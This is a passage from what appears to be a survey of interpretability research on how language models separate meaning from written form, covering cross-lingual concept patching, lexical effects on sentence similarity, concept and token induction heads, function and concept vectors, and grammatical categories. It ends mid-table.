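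Verma and colleagues disagree with Karne less than it seems, because they studied only units that mark a language. This excluded the features that would carry a shared meaning, such as a feature for bridges that responds in Hindi, English and Russian. Their romanised texts also came from a transliteration program, a form of writing that models are rarely exposed to, whereas both Serbian scripts are in everyday use. So a model can have shared features for content alongside separate markers for each script.

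Their interventions support this reading. In a small Llama model, they took the neurons tied to Hindi in its own script and set them to their average values on English text. The model switched to fluent English. When they did the same to neurons that respond to Hindi in both scripts, the model's ability to predict Hindi text barely changed. The script-specific neurons therefore seem to control which language the model writes.

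Keeping track of script also helps a model produce its next token in the right one. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) reports that linear probes in later layers distinguish sentences in native script from romanised ones almost perfectly, and that the representations of the two versions become less similar with depth. This matches the growing gap between the Serbian scripts in Karne's features.

### Moving a concept from one language to another

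Interventions can show that a model uses a shared code, which feature overlap can't. *When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed example. It uses activation patching, which replaces hidden states from one run of a model with hidden states from another. Dumas and colleagues (2025) had already applied this technique to concepts in several languages.

Körner and colleagues, for example, have the model translate the word for "mill" from Spanish into English and from Polish into Russian, and average the hidden states at the word's last token. They then have the model translate the Estonian word for "skirt" into French, but from a middle layer onwards they replace the hidden states for "skirt" with this average. The model writes "moulin", the French word for "mill".

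Neither Estonian nor French contributed to the average. If the model stored "mill" separately for each language, the average would be a meaningless mixture, and nothing in it would lead the model to output a French word. The result therefore requires that the averaged languages share a representation that the model can express in French.

Körner and colleagues ran their systematic tests on EuroLLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, using 256 pairs of nouns and English, Russian and Chinese as output languages. For most language pairs, the patched model produced the new concept's word at least as often as the unpatched model did when translating that concept. They tested 26 versions of the model saved during training, and the effect appeared early. They saw no sign of a long initial phase in which each language had its own representations.

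Native speakers also examined the outputs, and their judgements show that some of the apparent improvement over ordinary translation is a change in which sense of a word the model translates. The French "avocat" can mean a lawyer or an avocado. The model translated it as "avocado" without patching and as "attorney", the answer in the dataset, with patching. The patched-in average came from languages that have different words for the two, so it had lost the ambiguity. When patching failed, the output was more often partly right than wrong, for example "dress" for "skirt" or "drink" for "liquor".

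Sharing was also uneven across languages and words. Patching helped most when the output was in English, which dominates the training data, followed by Chinese and then Russian, and it helped less with rare words. Smaller tests on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters gave similar results. These experiments all used single nouns in a translation task, which may rely on shared representations more than other tasks do.

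Steering between languages has given weaker results. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) reports that adding directions for bilingual concepts to Qwen3-4B's hidden states systematically changed the model's predictions, but that the effects were limited and depended on the language pair and tokenization.

### When shared words outweigh a shared meaning

None of these experiments separates the effect of wording from the effect of meaning. An unrelated sentence differs from the original in both, so a high overlap between paraphrases could come from shared words or shared meaning. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, June 2026) tests the effects of wording and meaning against each other.

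Their test uses three sentences. The anchor might be "A motorcycle is parked inside of a building". The paraphrase, "The building contains the parked motorcycle", keeps the meaning and changes the wording. The distractor changes only "inside" to "outside", so it has nearly all of the anchor's words but contradicts it. The model passes if the anchor and the paraphrase are the closest pair:

success rate = share of triplets for which d(a, p) < min{d(a, x), d(p, x)}

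Here a is the anchor, p the paraphrase and x the distractor, and d is the distance between two sentence vectors after scaling them to the same length. If the distances were random, the success rate would be one third. Rizwan and colleagues used either the hidden state of the last token or the average over all tokens as the sentence vector.

They tested Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models on about 4,750 triplets of image captions like the one above and on 5,000 factual statements whose distractors name a different person or place. Failures occurred at every depth. They were less frequent in the later layers, especially in models trained to follow instructions, but still common for the captions. The last token generally did worse than the average, most clearly on the factual statements.

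Each failure shows that the change of wording moved the vector at least as far as the change of meaning did. If the hidden states depended only on meaning, the anchor and the paraphrase would be at distance zero and the model would always pass. But a failure doesn't show that the model mostly ignores meaning, because sentences that differ in meaning can still be similar in content. Even a very abstract representation would place a sentence about a motorcycle outside a building close to one about a motorcycle inside it.

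Rizwan and colleagues also tested two embedding models, which are trained to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. Both were almost perfect on the factual statements. On the captions, they did well when the distractor changed the main object but had much more trouble when it changed attributes or relations. In one example, a child who "holds a spoon and looks at a cupcake" becomes one who looks at the spoon and holds the cupcake. Rizwan and colleagues suggest that this training rewards models for using the easiest signal, which is often the name of an object.

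The influence of wording has practical effects. BERTScore, a tool that uses hidden states to judge summaries, rated a text that reused the source's words without summarising it at least as highly as the real summary in 64% of cases. Rizwan and colleagues edited a model's weights to change one fact, then gave it prompts about other facts. Its most likely next token changed for 57% of the prompts worded like the edited one and for 49% of the others, so most of this damage had causes other than similar wording.

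Familiar wording also influences what models write. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) gave models the rules of invented languages that go against common patterns in text. The answers moved in the direction the rules required, but what usually sounds plausible still constrained them.

### What is accessible at which depth

To see whether the wording gradually disappears as a model works out the meaning, Rizwan and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer to identify the current token from its hidden state. The probe transforms the hidden state and compares the result with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. Its accuracy was very high in the first layers and lowest around the middle, then partly recovered before falling again near the end.

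Performance on text classification, retrieval and sentence similarity also stagnated or fell between about 40% and 60% of the way through the models, and recovered only later. The middle layers therefore didn't represent meaning more clearly as tokens became harder to identify. The models also failed on the triplets most often in these layers, so wording can affect the distance between two sentences' representations even where a probe has difficulty identifying individual tokens. However, performance on a reranking task was flat, and clustering tended to improve with depth. Rizwan and colleagues describe these middle layers as a transition between two ways of encoding the text, but their evidence is correlational.

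The results differ for single words. Tikhomirova and Wulff, whose study of 58 word properties was mentioned above for its use of control tasks, also compared layers. They calculated an average depth for each property, weighting each layer by how selectively a linear probe could recover the property there.

| Depth at which the property is most accessible | Examples |
|---|---|
| Earlier | how frequent a word is |
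| Later | how concrete it is, whether it is pleasant or unpleasant, its social meaning |

Tikhomirova and Wulff ranked the properties by depth in ten models and found a broadly similar order. The correlation between any two models' rankings was above 0.3, and it exceeded 0.7 for some pairs with the same type of architecture. The last layer was never the best place to read a property. In the five models that generate text from left to right, fewer than 1% of the best layers were in the final fifth of the network, probably because the final layers prepare the next token, which makes properties of the current word harder to read.

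These differences in depth are often small. When Tikhomirova and Wulff used words in natural contexts, selectivity stayed at 80–90% of its peak through much of the network. This is consistent with the dip in the middle layers, because a probe can recover one property of a word even where distances between whole sentences reflect meaning poorly. They measured only how accessible these properties are in English, so their results don't show whether other languages share the same codes. Several of the properties are also hard to separate, since frequent words tend to be familiar and learned early.

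### How high overlap and lexical influence fit together

Karne compared paraphrases with unrelated sentences, while Rizwan and colleagues compared them with sentences that have nearly the same words. One representation can do well in the first comparison and badly in the second. Suppose that every sentence activates 20 features and that the anchor has the following number in common with three others:

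| Compared with the anchor | Features in common | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 14 | 14/26 = 0.54 |
| Unrelated sentence | 9 | 9/31 = 0.29 |
| Distractor with one word changed | 18 | 18/22 = 0.82 |

The first two figures are close to Karne's averages within one script and suggest that the features follow meaning. The third is invented, but it would make the model fail the triplet test. Neither of Karne's studies includes such a distractor, so a high overlap may partly reflect a shared topic or shared words. This is especially a concern for the Serbian comparison, because transliteration keeps the same words and changes only their spelling. A model could produce a high overlap by linking each Cyrillic word to its Latin form, without representing the meaning of the whole sentence.

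The triplet test has the opposite weakness, because distance depends on every difference between two vectors, including those a probe would ignore. For example, hidden states might have two entries. The first is 1 if the motorcycle is inside and −1 if it is outside, and the second is 3 or −3 depending on which of two wordings the sentence uses. If the anchor is at (1, 3), the paraphrase is at (1, −3) and the distractor is at (−1, 3). The anchor is 6 units from its paraphrase and 2 from the distractor, so the model fails the test.

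Yet the code for "inside" in this example is abstract, because a probe trained on one wording makes no errors on the other. Rizwan and colleagues didn't train probes for the attributes and relations that their distractors change, so the failures don't show whether real models have abstract codes for them.

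## Which parts of a model carry meaning and which carry written form?

Researchers have found that language models use largely separate groups of attention heads to copy a sentence's exact words, as in quoting, and to express its meaning in different words, as in translating, though both groups can draw on the same hidden states. They have also found heads that represent a relation between words, such as "opposite of", in much the same way across languages and question formats. But these are mostly not the heads with the largest effect on the model's answers.

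### How a model copies text

An attention head selectively copies information between positions in a text, and some heads, called induction heads, use this to continue a sequence that has occurred before. If a text contains A followed by B, and A then appears again, these heads predict B. Suppose a tokenizer splits "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing". Once the word has appeared in a text, an induction head makes "ax" more likely after another "w".

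*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that this takes two layers because "ax" and the second "w" share no information at first. In an earlier layer, a head at "ax" attends to the previous position and adds the information that "w" came before. In a later layer, a head at the second "w" attends to the position with this information and copies "ax" from it.

This method doesn't depend on what the tokens mean, so it works even on random strings. But it can't explain translation. The French "pommes de terre" and the English "potatoes" have different numbers of tokens, so a model can't convert one into the other token by token. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) proposes that models also have concept induction heads, which copy a whole word as a unit of meaning. The idea comes from a theory of reading in which people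 have one route from letters to sounds and another from the written word directly to its meaning. One patient with a brain injury read "CANARY" as "parrot", which suggests that only the second route still worked.

To find such heads, they used activation patching on the output of one head at a time instead of on whole hidden states. The first prompt contained random tokens followed by a name several tokens long, then the same random tokens and the first token of the name. In the second prompt, they replaced everything before the repetition, which left nothing to copy. They then inserted a head's output at the last random token of the first run into the same place in the second run, and measured how much more likely the name's second token became. A head that copies only the next token would raise the probability of the name's first token, so a head that raises the probability of the second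 probably carries the whole name. To find token induction heads, they used random tokens in place of the name and measured the probability of the very next token.

In four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, a head's two scores were uncorrelated or negatively correlated. The two kinds of head also attend to different tokens. When Llama 2 7B is about to copy "windowpane", which it receives as "window", "p" and "ane", its token heads attend mainly to "window". Its concept heads attend to "ane", the first position where the model has the whole word, and a few heads do both.

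### What happens when either kind of head is missing

Feucht and colleagues then disabled the top-scoring heads of each kind by replacing their outputs with averages from unrelated text. The model had to continue lists of ten words, for example by translating or copying them. In Llama 2 7B, the two kinds of head mattered for different tasks.

| Task | Without concept heads | Without token heads |
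|---|---|---|
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | accuracy falls | little change |
| Copying random tokens | little change | accuracy falls |
| Copying English words | little change | little change |

Removing heads had opposite effects in the first two rows, which would not have happened if one group were more important or one task more fragile. The model can copy English words with either group of heads, so it still copies them when one group is removed.

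When the researchers removed 32 token heads from Llama 2 7B and asked it to copy a sentence exactly, it paraphrased the sentence. It changed "in many cases have caught myself" to "have caught myself many times" and left out "not without pleasure", but kept the image of light from a "fiery orb". Given a Python loop that collects every second item of a list, Llama 3 8B wrote a one-line version that does the same thing. These are individual examples, and the researchers chose 32 because removing that many heads produced paraphrases without stopping the copying altogether. Still, the examples show that a model can lose much of its access to the wording of a text and keep most of the content.

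The separation was less clean in other cases. Removing token heads from Pythia 6.9B also made it worse at translation and at producing synonyms and antonyms. Pythia was trained on far less text than the other models, and the researchers suggest that its two kinds of head may not have fully separated. Removing concept heads from OLMo 2 7B also made it worse at copying random tokens. In Llama 2 7B, removing concept heads damaged translation less when a word was a single token, presumably because a head that copies the token then copies the whole word.

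Concept heads carry a word's meaning from one position to another in a form that the model can express in another language. Feucht and colleagues had Llama 2 7B translate the word for "child" from Spanish into Italian, then inserted the outputs of its concept heads into a run that was translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model then wrote the Chinese word for "child". Körner and colleagues obtained a similar result by replacing whole hidden states, while in Feucht and colleagues' experiment the outputs of about 80 heads were enough.

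Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, looked for the same two routes in a different task. The text refers to a technician as "he" and then to a customer as "she", and the model has to supply the pronoun in a new sentence about the technician. Repeating the latest pronoun gives "she", while retrieving the one linked to the technician gives "he". The researchers used patching to find the attention heads involved in each strategy, then disabled those heads.

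In a small OLMo 2 model, disabling 11 heads that retrieve the linked pronoun cut accuracy from 94% to 16%, while disabling 11 random heads lowered it by only 7 points. The heads that repeat the latest pronoun were harder to isolate, since dozens usually had to be disabled before the results changed. But in Qwen2.5 7B, disabling just one of them raised accuracy from 46% to 90%, which suggests that repeating the latest pronoun competes with retrieving the linked one.

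This supports a division between copying a token and retrieving something linked to a word, but it doesn't show that the heads are the same ones. All the pronouns were single tokens, each test used only 50 examples, and in Llama 3.1 8B, disabling the retrieval heads did no more damage than disabling random ones. The retrieval route also isn't always more accurate, because it seems to carry stereotypes about an occupation as well as the pronoun given in the text.

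### Separating meaning from form in a hidden state

In November 2025, Feucht and colleagues used the weights of both kinds of head to separate the information in a single hidden state. Each head has a value matrix V, which compresses a hidden state x into a shorter vector, and an output matrix O, which expands this to full length. The product OVx is what the head would add if it attended only to that position. Multiplying by OV therefore extracts the information that the head passes on. They summed these products over the 80 heads with the highest concept-copying scores:

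L = Σ OₕVₕ

They call this matrix a concept lens. The same sum over 80 token heads gives a token lens.

To solve Athens − Greece + China, they gave Llama 2 7B the phrase "She travelled to Athens" and took the hidden state of the last token at one layer. They did the same with the other words and multiplied each hidden state by the lens. They then computed

L·x(Athens) − L·x(Greece) + L·x(China)

and checked which word in the task had the nearest vector after the same multiplication.

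To see why the lens helps, suppose a hidden state has three entries. The first identifies the country, the second is 1 for capitals and 0 for countries, and the third depends only on how the word is written.

| Word | Hidden state | After the lens |
|---|---|---|
| Athens | (1, 1, 4) | (1, 1) |
| Greece | (1, 0, −2) | (1, 0) |
| China | (2, 0, −3) | (2, 0) |
| Beijing | (2, 1, −4) | (2, 1) |
| Athens − Greece + China | (2, 1, 3) | (2, 1) |

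The raw result is 7 units from Beijing and 1.4 from Athens, so the nearest word is wrong. After the lens removes the third entry, the result is exactly Beijing.

In the real model, the lens raised accuracy on capitals from 47% to 80%, which is about how accurately the model itself names capitals when given five examples. The lens can't have learned the relation, because the researchers chose the heads for copying text and didn't fit the lens to any capitals. The result also shows that the step from country to capital points in roughly the same direction for different countries, which is what the parallelism score measures.

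The token lens works better for many spelling changes, such as the one in coding − code + dance = dancing.

| Relation | Example | Lens that works |
|---|---|---|
| Country and capital | Greece, Athens | concept |
| Male and female relatives | uncle, aunt | concept |
| Verb and its "-ing" form | code, coding | token |
| Singular and plural noun | cow, cows | both |
| Verb with and without "-s" | search, searches | token |

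The last two rows involve almost the same change in spelling. But "cows" also means more than one cow, while the ending of "searches" mostly makes the verb agree with its subject. Feucht and colleagues suggest this difference is why the concept lens works for plural nouns but fails for these verbs.

Some relations didn't work well with either lens. Accuracy was lower on "-ing" forms than on capitals, although the task looks simpler, and the wrong answer was often one of the words in the sum. For comparatives and superlatives, such as "bigger" and "greatest", the selected heads did no better than the sum of all the model's heads.

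A single vector offset can't map opposites to each other in both directions. If adding a vector v turns "possible" into "impossible", and adding v again has to turn "impossible" back into "possible", then 2v = 0 and v is zero. Relations that give many words the same answer, such as a word's first letter, are also hard to express as a single offset. Failure on these tasks is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing, and a probe might still find it.

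The concept lens is an imperfect filter because, although one head passes on information from only a small part of the space, the sum of 80 heads passes on something from all 4,096 dimensions. Reducing each lens to its 256 strongest directions didn't lower accuracy, so the information needed for these tasks occupies a much smaller space. In the one model studied, the choice of directions determines whether a reader recovers meaning or written form from the same hidden state.

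### Heads that tell the model what to do with a word

To answer a question, a model has to work out what to do with a word's meaning as well as copy it. After "hot: cold, fast: slow, good:", for example, it has to work out that it should give an opposite. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) isolates a vector that carries this instruction.

They ran a model on many prompts with examples of one relation and averaged each head's output at the last token. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompts no longer demonstrated any relation, and replaced one head's output with its average from the intact prompts:

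effect of the head = P(correct answer after replacement) − P(correct answer before)

They averaged this effect over many tasks and picked the heads with the largest values, ten of them in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. A task's function vector is the sum of these heads' average outputs on that task. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) illustrates that adding the antonym vector to the prompt "good:", without any examples, can make the model answer "bad".

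Across six tasks, adding function vectors to prompts without examples raised accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8% to 84% in Llama 2 70B. These figures cover only words the model got right when given ten examples. The vectors also worked outside question-and-answer prompts. When GPT-J completed a sentence about what a word "usually means", adding the antonym vector raised the share of completions that were opposites from 0.3% to 68%.

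The heads behind function vectors play a different role from concept heads. When Feucht and colleagues moved the outputs of function-vector heads from a French–English translation into a German–Russian one, Llama 2 7B translated the original German word into English instead of Russian, so the output language changed but the meaning did not. The same intervention failed to switch the output from Chinese to Italian, however.

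*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) reports a similar division in models that process images and text. Replacing the outputs of 32 heads changed the concept in 71.5% of cases and never changed the language, while replacing the outputs of 16 other heads changed the language every time.

Todd and colleagues also tested 20 other ways of laying out the prompt. The vectors still raised accuracy on prompts without examples from 6% to 40%, and they concluded that function vectors are robust to changes of context. But a vector from one format can work in another even if prompts in the second format produce a different vector. Testing whether the representation itself is the same requires extracting vectors from several formats and comparing them.

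### The same relation in three formats

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) made this comparison for seven relations: antonyms, synonyms, categories, cause and effect, translation, past tense and plurals. They tested each relation in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. They ran 50 prompts for each combination of relation and format, 1,050 in total, on two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen2.5 models.

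The study selected attention heads in two ways. Activation patching, applied as in the work on function vectors but across all the formats, identified heads that help produce the right answer. Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, identified heads whose output depends on the relation and not on the format.

For each head, every pair of prompts has a cosine between the head's two outputs and a label, which is 1 if both prompts have the same relation and 0 if they don't. The head's score is the rank correlation between the cosines and the labels. A small example with four prompts and two imaginary heads shows what makes the score high.

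| Pair of prompts | Same relation? | Cosine, head A | Cosine, head B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym open-ended, antonym multiple choice | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Category open-ended, category multiple choice | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Antonym open-ended, category open-ended | 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Antonym multiple choice, category multiple choice | 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Antonym open-ended, category multiple choice | 0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
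| Antonym multiple choice, category open-ended | 0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Head A groups prompts by relation and scores 0.87, while Head B groups them by format and scores 0. Opiełka and colleagues sum the outputs of the highest-scoring heads and call the result a concept vector.

In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors from the same type of question were very similar, with an average cosine of 0.90. But for one relation, the vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were almost at right angles. Using only the three attention heads that ranked among the ten most effective in every format did not change this. Concept vectors grouped by relation rather than by question format, although they kept some trace of the format.

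The two methods also selected mostly different heads. Their top-20 lists shared one head in Llama 3.1 8B, none in Llama 3.1 70B, four in Qwen2.5 7B and one in Qwen2.5 72B. The top-100 lists overlapped more, sharing 39 heads in Qwen2.5 7B and six in Llama 3.1 70B.

Two function vectors can have a cosine near zero and still share a component. The vectors (1, 5, 0) and (1, 0, 5) have a cosine of 0.04 but the same first entry. If that entry stood for "antonym" and the others for the format, the model could still get the relation from either vector. There is some evidence for such a shared part. When the researchers moved head outputs from multiple-choice prompts into open-ended English ones, the most effective head raised the probability of the right answer by 23 percentage points on average. In the opposite direction, the largest effect was 2 points.

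### Does the more abstract vector control the answer?

Opiełka and colleagues tested the vectors on prompts with two conflicting patterns: three antonym pairs followed by two English-to-French translations. Each prompt ended with a new word, such as "salty", for the model to respond to. Without steering, Llama 3.1 70B gave a 49% probability to the first token of "salé", the French translation, and 2% to "sweet", the antonym. The researchers then added antonym vectors from each of the three formats and recorded which token gained the most probability.

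| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet" (+56 points) | "sweet" (+49) |
| Open-ended, French | "su" (+31) | "sweet" (+54) |
| Multiple choice, English | opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

The token "su" can begin "sucré", a French word for "sweet", and the bracket comes from the labels on the multiple-choice options. The function vectors therefore carried the language or layout of their source into the new prompt. The concept vectors led to "sweet" each time. In another test, concept vectors from English prompts made the model produce Spanish opposites when the examples were in Spanish, so they don't simply encode "English antonym".

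This example is favourable because the researchers had tuned the steering strength and the number of heads on antonyms. Across relations, function vectors generally had the larger effect when the formats matched, and concept vectors were more consistent when they didn't. Concept vectors don't always have this advantage, since in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025), antonym vectors of both kinds from multiple-choice prompts had almost no steering effect.

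Concept vectors also did little when the prompt contained no examples. In the 2025 study, function vectors reached about 58% accuracy on such prompts in Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 2% for concept vectors. Concept vectors seem able to strengthen a relation that the prompt already suggests, but unable to make the model apply one that the prompt doesn't suggest. Patching also suggests this, since none of the top five concept heads in Llama 3.1 70B was among the five most effective heads in patching, even when the researchers moved outputs between formats.

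The components that represent a relation most consistently aren't necessarily the ones that contribute most to the answer. Opiełka and colleagues offer two explanations. Concept heads may detect the relation and pass it to function-vector heads, which apply it. Or concept heads may belong to a backup mechanism that the model doesn't normally need.

Patching one head at a time can't settle this, because it can miss heads that matter only as a group. For example, *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that five known induction heads in GPT-2 small accounted for 61% of the improvement the model gets from copying earlier text. Disabling the whole group of 30 heads they belong to removed 95% of that improvement, although the other 25 had almost no effect individually. Concept heads could have a similar joint effect.

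### Relations without a shared vector

Opiełka and colleagues (2025) also tested "previous" and "next", and found no shared vector for either. One version of the task used familiar lists, such as the days of the week. In two others, the model had to find the letter or word before or after a star in a jumbled row. The best attention head had a similarity score of 0.16, compared with 0.75 for antonyms, categories and translation.

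Llama 3.1 70B still reached 98% accuracy on familiar lists and 62% on the rows. The researchers suspected it used a different method for each kind of material, so they tested it on puzzles with reordered alphabets. If "abc" becomes "abd", then "ghi" should become "ghj", but reordering the alphabet changes the answer. The model got 35% right with the normal alphabet, 10% after a slight reordering and none after a larger one, even though the prompt showed the new order. Its vectors for "next" formed a separate cluster for each task.

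The lack of a shared vector is consistent with these failures but doesn't establish their cause. The method would miss a nonlinear representation of "next". Knowing that Tuesday follows Monday and finding the letter after a star are different operations, so the model may not represent them as one relation.

A shared vector also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. For antonyms and categories, concept vectors sometimes indicated the right relation even when the model answered incorrectly. A model may represent the antonym relation and still produce the wrong word, or an opposite that isn't in the answer key.

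### When an abstract code does drive the answer

Representations that stay stable across contexts can also have large effects. In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and asked for the word each one described. They found that the middle and late layers of Llama 3.1 70B shared a set of directions in which the concepts kept a similar arrangement when the examples in the prompt changed.

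They then corrupted the description in the question and restored only the part of the hidden state that lay along these directions. At the best layer, this recovered 98% of the lost log-probability of the right word. When the description was intact, removing the same part reduced the probability of the right word by more than half at the most sensitive layers. Keeping only this part left performance almost unchanged, except in the final layers.

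This doesn't contradict the results on function vectors. Xu and colleagues varied the examples but kept the prompt's layout the same, so their directions could depend on the format as strongly as function vectors do. They also studied a large part of the hidden state, while Opiełka and colleagues compared individual heads.

Their transfer test also shows that the same arrangement of concepts can support transfer between contexts even if its directions have rotated. They took the difference between two concepts in one context, rotated it to fit a second context, and added it to a hidden state there, which moved the answer towards the intended concept. They had learned the rotation from other concepts. A linear probe with fixed weights has no such rotation, so it can't correct for the change in direction.

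## Where do grammatical categories fall between meaning and form?

Language models represent grammatical categories partly through codes that many words share and partly through information specific to one word, construction or written form. For example, a probe that recognises English plurals may have learned the category, the usual "-s" ending or a list of plural words.

### Inflection and word identity

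A model might group "walked" with "walk", which is the same word, or with "jumped", which has the same tense. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) trained linear probes on 25 models and six languages to predict a word's dictionary form ("walk" for "walked") and its inflection, such as past or plural.

| What the probe predicts | Accuracy, first layers | Accuracy, last layers | Selectivity |
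|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | mostly 0.9–1.0 | mostly 0.9–1.0 | 0.4–0.6 |
| Dictionary form | 0.8–1.0 | lower, in the worst case about 0.25 | near 0 |

The near-zero selectivity means a probe can learn random labels for words as easily as their dictionary forms. This is largely due to the task, since a dictionary form is little more than a label for one word. The result for inflection is more informative because it suggests that words with the same inflection share something a probe can use.

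The shared part could still be the written ending. Li and Subramani didn't examine cases in which one form has two functions, such as "walk" in "to walk" and "they walk". Accuracy was also lower for rare categories. In one Qwen2.5 model, it averaged 0.97 for singular nouns but only 0.63 for superlatives. The researchers could steer hidden states towards a different inflection, but they measured the effect with another classifier, so they didn't show that the models use this representation when they generate text.

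### Does the model follow the category or the written form?

In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) used sparse autoencoders to find features for plural nouns in Pythia-70M. When they removed these features from a plural subject, as in "the men in the park", the model continued with singular verbs such as "is" instead of "are". Adding the features to singular subjects had the opposite effect. Features for singular nouns were less effective, which suggests that the model marks plurals and treats singular as the default. Two larger models gave similar results.

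Some of the features were narrower than the category. One seemed specific to plural words for people, such as "children". Another affected the verb only when other words separated it from its subject.

There is also evidence that number doesn't depend on spelling. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) introduced new words with no "-s" to mark the plural, and indicated whether each was singular or plural only through a source other than text. The models still generalised number agreement to these words to some extent. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) found that, for most of the grammatical concepts studied, several features matter in nearly all the languages tested, even though the endings differ.

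German articles show the influence of written form more clearly. "Der" goes with masculine subjects, but also with feminine nouns in the dative and genitive cases. In *Understanding or Memorizing?*, Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026) looked for small changes to a model's weights that would swap one article for another in a single grammatical setting, such as "der" and "die" before subjects. They trained each change not to affect any other setting. In five of six models, the probability of "der" still shifted before feminine nouns in the dative and genitive, in the direction predicted by the shared written form and against the grammatical rule. Other shifts followed the rule, so the researchers describe the result as a mixture.

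The shifts were usually smaller than one percentage point. The researchers also compared the 1,000 weights that each change affected most. For changes involving the same two articles, the highest overlap averaged 75–90%, compared with 39% for a control group with different articles. This overlap is weaker evidence for memorisation than it looks, because changes that affect the same output words would probably share weights even in a model that followed the rules perfectly.

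### How general is the signal for an ungrammatical sentence?

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, asked whether models have a common direction for grammatical errors of different kinds. Their probe is the difference between two averages:

θ = average state of grammatical sentences − average state of ungrammatical sentences

It classifies a sentence with the centred hidden state x as grammatical if θ·x is positive.

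The researchers used 40 datasets of sentence pairs, such as "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump". Each dataset contains one kind of error, and related datasets are grouped into phenomena, such as agreement. In each of 25 models, the researchers trained a separate probe on each dataset and tested it on all 40. They did this at the word where the error becomes certain and again at the final punctuation mark. They counted a probe as successful if it beat probes trained on shuffled labels by a statistically significant margin of at least 5 percentage points.

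| | At the error | At the end of the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the success rate when tests on the same phenomenon are left out | 4.1 points | 2.2 points |
| Accuracy advantage of probes tested on their own phenomenon | 14.0 points | 6.6 points |

The probes transfer widely but lose accuracy. The success rate at the end of the sentence ranged from 8% in the smallest model to 94% in Llama 3.1 8B. But the threshold for success is low, and even the five strongest models averaged only about 67% accuracy on English. This suggests that many kinds of error share a weak direction, and that particular phenomena also have stronger signals.

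A probe might also succeed by detecting improbable sentences. To test this, Li and Kim trained probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, reversing the usual relationship between grammaticality and probability. Average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model. Removing directions for plausibility, truth and similar properties also made little difference, except in some small models. When the researchers trained probes on English and tested them on five other languages, the success rate fell only slightly in two Llama models but sharply in OLMo 7B and Qwen3 4B.

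These experiments don't show whether the models use the common direction, but interventions suggest that they do use a shared code for filler-gap constructions, such as "What did she buy?", where "what" fills a gap after "buy". *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (2025) found that an intervention learned on one construction produced the expected behaviour in others. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) notes that the sharing was uneven. Frequent constructions contributed more to it, and the effects were stronger when both sentences were about living things or both were about objects.

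### Separating syntax from meaning

If a model encodes grammar separately from meaning, it should be possible to remove a sentence's structure from a hidden state and keep its meaning. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, tried this on the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-V3. They averaged the hidden states of sentences with the same sequence of word classes, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". The meanings differ, so they should largely cancel out, leaving a syntactic centroid. To get a semantic centroid, they averaged the hidden states of one sentence's translations into six languages.

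They then subtracted the part of a sentence's hidden state along one of its centroids. They tested whether a linear probe could identify the sequence of word classes, and whether a search would place the sentence's paraphrase among the three closest candidates.

| Centroid removed | Word classes identified | Paraphrase found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 85% |
| Syntactic | 10% | 90% |
| Semantic | 85% | 66% |

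Removing another sentence's centroid lowered these scores by at most 4 points. Syntax and meaning therefore lie along directions separate enough that removing one leaves most of the other intact.

The results were less clear-cut when Acevedo and colleagues compared which sentences were nearest neighbours. Removing the syntactic centroid made paraphrases noticeably less similar, while removing the semantic centroid hardly changed the similarity of sentences with the same structure, so it's unclear how much meaning depends on the syntactic directions. The centroids accounted for at most about 40% of the squared length of the hidden states, and the sentences had no more than ten words.

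Sentences with the same structure had similar representations at every layer, while those of paraphrases became similar only towards the middle of the model. Li and Subramani's probes likewise detected inflection at every depth.

### A word effect, a class effect and an interaction

A model's behaviour doesn't reliably show how it stores a grammatical category. *Humans and transformer LMs* (2026) found that GPT-2 learned constructions for whole classes of words before it learned details about individual words. This looks like abstraction, but *Exemplars in Disguise* (2026) showed that models that only store examples can produce the same pattern.

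In October 2026, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues examined the hidden states directly in *Everyone Was Right*. They averaged a word's hidden states over many sentences, separately for each grammatical class, and split each average into four parts:

M(word, class) = μ + α(word) + β(class) + γ(word, class)

Here μ is the average over all words and classes, α is what a word keeps in every class, and β is what a class adds to every word. The interaction γ is whatever remains. Suppose that hidden states have two entries and that the model knows two words:

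| | Noun | Verb | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
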